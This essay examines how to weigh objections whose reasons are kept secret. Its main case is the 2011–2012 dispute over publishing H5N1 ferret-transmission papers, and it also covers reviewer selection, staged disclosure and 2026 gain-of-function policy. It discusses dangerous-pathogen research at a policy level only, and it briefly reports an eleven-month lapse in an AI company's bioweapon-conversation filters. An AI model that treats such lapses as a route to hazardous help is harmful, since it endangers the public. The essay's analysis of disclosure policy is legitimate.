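Refusing to give reasons usually counts against an objector. Suppose people with a good reason refuse to give it only 10% of the time, while people without one refuse 70% of the time. A refusal then divides the odds that the objector has a good reason by 7. But if a good reason would be dangerous to share, people who have one might refuse 95% of the time. A refusal then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4, so it is hardly evidence either way. An honest objector in this position would say "I cannot tell you why", but so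 could someone who is mistaken or wants to stop a rival's work.

Secrecy also prevents a warning from becoming stronger evidence. One careful objector raises the probability of danger from 10% to 31%. Suppose critics would refute three quarters of false warnings, but no true ones, if the arguments were published. If she publishes hers and it survives, the likelihood ratio of her warning rises from 4 to 16, and the probability of danger rises to 64%. If the critics refute it, her warning was false. If she keeps the argument secret, the probability stays at 31%.

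Publishing the plan to see whether anyone misuses it would be a poor way for the teacher to settle the matter. He couldn't take it back, and a year without misuse would be about as weak a sign of safety as a few lessons without a burn.

### The bird flu papers

Scientists and officials faced this problem in 2011 with two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. It rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Nobody was sure whether it could evolve to spread easily between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

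Fouchier wanted to publish his paper, but he also called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Outsiders could reasonably take this seriously because it didn't help his case for publishing. But scientists announcing a result also have an interest in making it sound important.

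The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, though its advice wasn't binding. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), members said they had been unanimous and that the recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought a pandemic caused by such a virus could be catastrophic, and that publishing in full would do more harm than good.

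In February 2012 the World Health Organization invited 22 people to Geneva, including some who were directly involved in the research. They read the complete and shortened papers under strict security and reached the opposite conclusion, preferring full publication on public health grounds, although they wanted a safety review and a plan for explaining the research to the public first. They also thought removing the details wouldn't work, because the methods were so widely used that a knowledgeable scientist could infer what was missing, and because nobody had a practical way to send the details only to those who needed them.

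The board met again on 29 and 30 March, after the researchers had provided more data and revised their papers. Members heard new information about the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the votes and the reasons.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Should Kawaoka's revised paper appear in full? | Yes, unanimously | None |
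| Should the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper appear? | Yes, after further changes (12 members) | No (6 members) |
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | Not as written, because the mutations didn't seem to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because the modified virus seemed as harmful as the original strain and spread between ferrets |
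| Would the details help public health? | They might improve the monitoring of flu in animals and people | Probably not soon, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and monitoring was too slow |

All eighteen voters had read the same paper and still disagreed about what the virus could do, so withheld reasons can't have been the only cause.

The twelve votes to publish also didn't mean that twelve members thought the paper was safe. The board said that both revised papers still raised concerns about misuse. In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns gave another reason for the reversal. The board had found that it "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for passing on the redacted details and no agency would take on the job. Someone who thinks a paper is dangerous may still vote to publish it if the only alternative is impractical.

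Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a letter that the way officials had arranged the March meeting led to its result. He said the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody who did frontline monitoring of the virus had spoken. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said Osterholm had made valid points. This account comes from CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), which Osterholm's own research centre published.

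*NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), from the same outlet, reported the reply. Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research and organised the meeting, said that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and hadn't commented on it. She also said that a WHO official and one from the Department of Agriculture had represented experts on monitoring the virus, and that many members had found the briefing "thorough and helpful".

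An outsider could check whether Osterholm had replied to an email about the agenda, but not whether the briefing was any good, because it was classified. The original dispute had also been about secret evidence. His complaint about the choice of experts is easier to assess, and serious, since people who do such research stand to lose if others restrict it. But it doesn't show that the majority misjudged the virus.

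According to *The Scientist*, the director of the NIH announced on 20 April that the government agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No one is known to have misused either paper, but that is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

### Ways to examine a withheld argument

The most common way to check reasons that cannot be published is to show the full argument to a few trusted, cleared reviewers. Because they can judge the argument itself, their verdict is better evidence than the opinion of someone who has seen only a summary. Outsiders still have to trust the reviewers, and a panel's verdict may depend on who is on it and what they are asked. The biosecurity board and the WHO's group reached opposite conclusions within three months, so anyone who heard from only one of them would have seen an apparent consensus.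 The board weighed misuse against benefits, while the WHO's group looked for a practical solution on public health grounds.

Reviewers can also miss whatever the material leaves out. In 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. SecureBio described its review as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Anthropic later disclosed that filters against conversations about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms its contractors used. It raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", as Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes. Anthropic said it had found the problem after publishing the first report, so no review of that report could have revealed it.

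**A reviewer chosen by the proponent.** If the teacher distrusts the objectors, he can choose someone to hear their secret reasons. She will probably lean his way, so she will be more convincing if she agrees with the objectors. Suppose she calls 60% of dangerous plans dangerous and 5% of safe ones. A reviewer chosen by the objectors might call 95% of dangerous plans dangerous and 40% of safe ones. The table assumes a 10% probability of danger before the review.

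| Who chose the reviewer | Probability of danger if the reviewer says "dangerous" | If the reviewer says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| The proponent | 57% | 4.5% |
| Someone neutral | 31% | 2.7% |
| The objectors | 21% | 0.9% |

A reviewer's verdict is most persuasive when it goes against the side that picked the reviewer. If each side picks one reviewer and each reviewer supports the side that picked them, their verdicts cancel out and the probability stays at 10%.

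The teacher should name his reviewer before she hears the reasons, and she should announce her verdict whatever it is, so that he can't ask several people and report only the one who agrees with him. The method still fails if he chooses someone who can't follow the argument, because her verdict would then show only whom she trusts.

Reviewers can each write down a verdict and a probability before they talk, as the four colleagues could have done before lunch. The board voted in March after two days of presentations and discussion, so outsiders can't tell how many of the twelve had already made up their minds and how many followed a persuasive speaker.

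A mixed panel would waste much of its knowledge if its members only gave separate verdicts. A flu specialist may not know how a hostile group would obtain equipment, and a security expert may not know whether a mutation makes a virus weaker. The reviewers should therefore write their first verdicts separately, discuss the argument, and then write new verdicts. If ten of them change their minds after one presentation, somebody should check that presentation especially carefully. Even with these steps, the reviewers may share a mistake if they all read the same incomplete file.

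Objectors can disclose their argument in stages, starting with the least hazardous part. They might publish their conclusion, then show the details to a few specialists, and publish the rest only if the specialists think it safe. Each stage gives more people a chance to find a mistake while the objectors can still stop. They can't undo the first stage, though, and if the hazard is an idea, publishing even the conclusion may reveal it.

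The board's December 2011 advice, a form of staged disclosure, failed because nobody had built the system it needed. American policy also left little room for it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive allowed basic research results to be published freely or classified, with almost nothing in between, and that journals have nearly always chosen to publish in full. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that the disputes over horsepox and the reconstructed 1918 flu virus also ended in publication, and that only a minority of life science journals have written policies for assessing such risks. An editor's decision to publish is therefore weak evidence that the editor thought a paper was safe.

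A more recent proposal, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, would fill this gap. It recommends that institutions and journals review hazardous papers before submission and agree on criteria for removing or delaying details. Approved researchers could read sensitive data on secure platforms that record who views it. These records would help trace a leak but couldn't undo the disclosure.

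### Reviewing research before anyone does it

In March 2012 the board also urged officials to look for dangers early in a project, not when a paper is ready to print. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, goes much further by banning federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a microbe or toxin more harmful, with serious consequences for society. Borderline projects can still receive money after reviews by the institution, the government and an independent outside body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

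In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) believes the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and the creation of mirror organisms. He writes for a group that campaigns against risky virus research. Other specialists fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, Infection Control Today, 2026). The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, so nobody can yet judge how the outside body will work.

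If reviewers stop an experiment before it starts, there are no dangerous results to hide, but they have to decide with less evidence. Before the ferret experiments, they would have had to guess whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. If they had refused permission, nobody would have learned from those experiments whether the fear was justified.

### What suppression costs

Withholding the H5N1 papers would have had drawbacks even if it had worked. Participants in the WHO meeting thought the findings could help laboratories notice dangerous strains sooner. The board's majority worried that the countries where the virus circulates, which supply many of the samples, would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding information that could protect them.

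Trying to suppress an idea can also attract the people it is meant to be kept from. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post in 2010 also drew readers to it.

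These examples are memorable because the bans failed. Hardly anyone hears about censorship that quietly succeeds, so we can't tell from these examples how often suppression backfires, and Bostrom doesn't try to estimate it. But it makes sense to expect more trouble from a public ban on something people can still find than from a decision not to write it down.

Secrecy also gives power to the people who keep the secret. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status, so insiders tend to see publication as a threat. This is a reason to check insiders' claims, though people with a real secret to protect would have the same status. Bostrom adds that making convenient exceptions to the habit of telling the truth may weaken the habit.

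He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information can far exceed its risks. When people need to act, they can sometimes put less effort into finding the information. If people are in danger because they know only part of the truth, telling them more may help.

If the demonstration is still safe to perform without the step that worries the colleague, the magazine's editor could leave that step out and not mention the cut. That would attract less attention than a ban, but readers can't challenge a decision they don't know about. The editor could write down the reason for the cut and ask someone outside the magazine to check each year whether it still needs to be secret.
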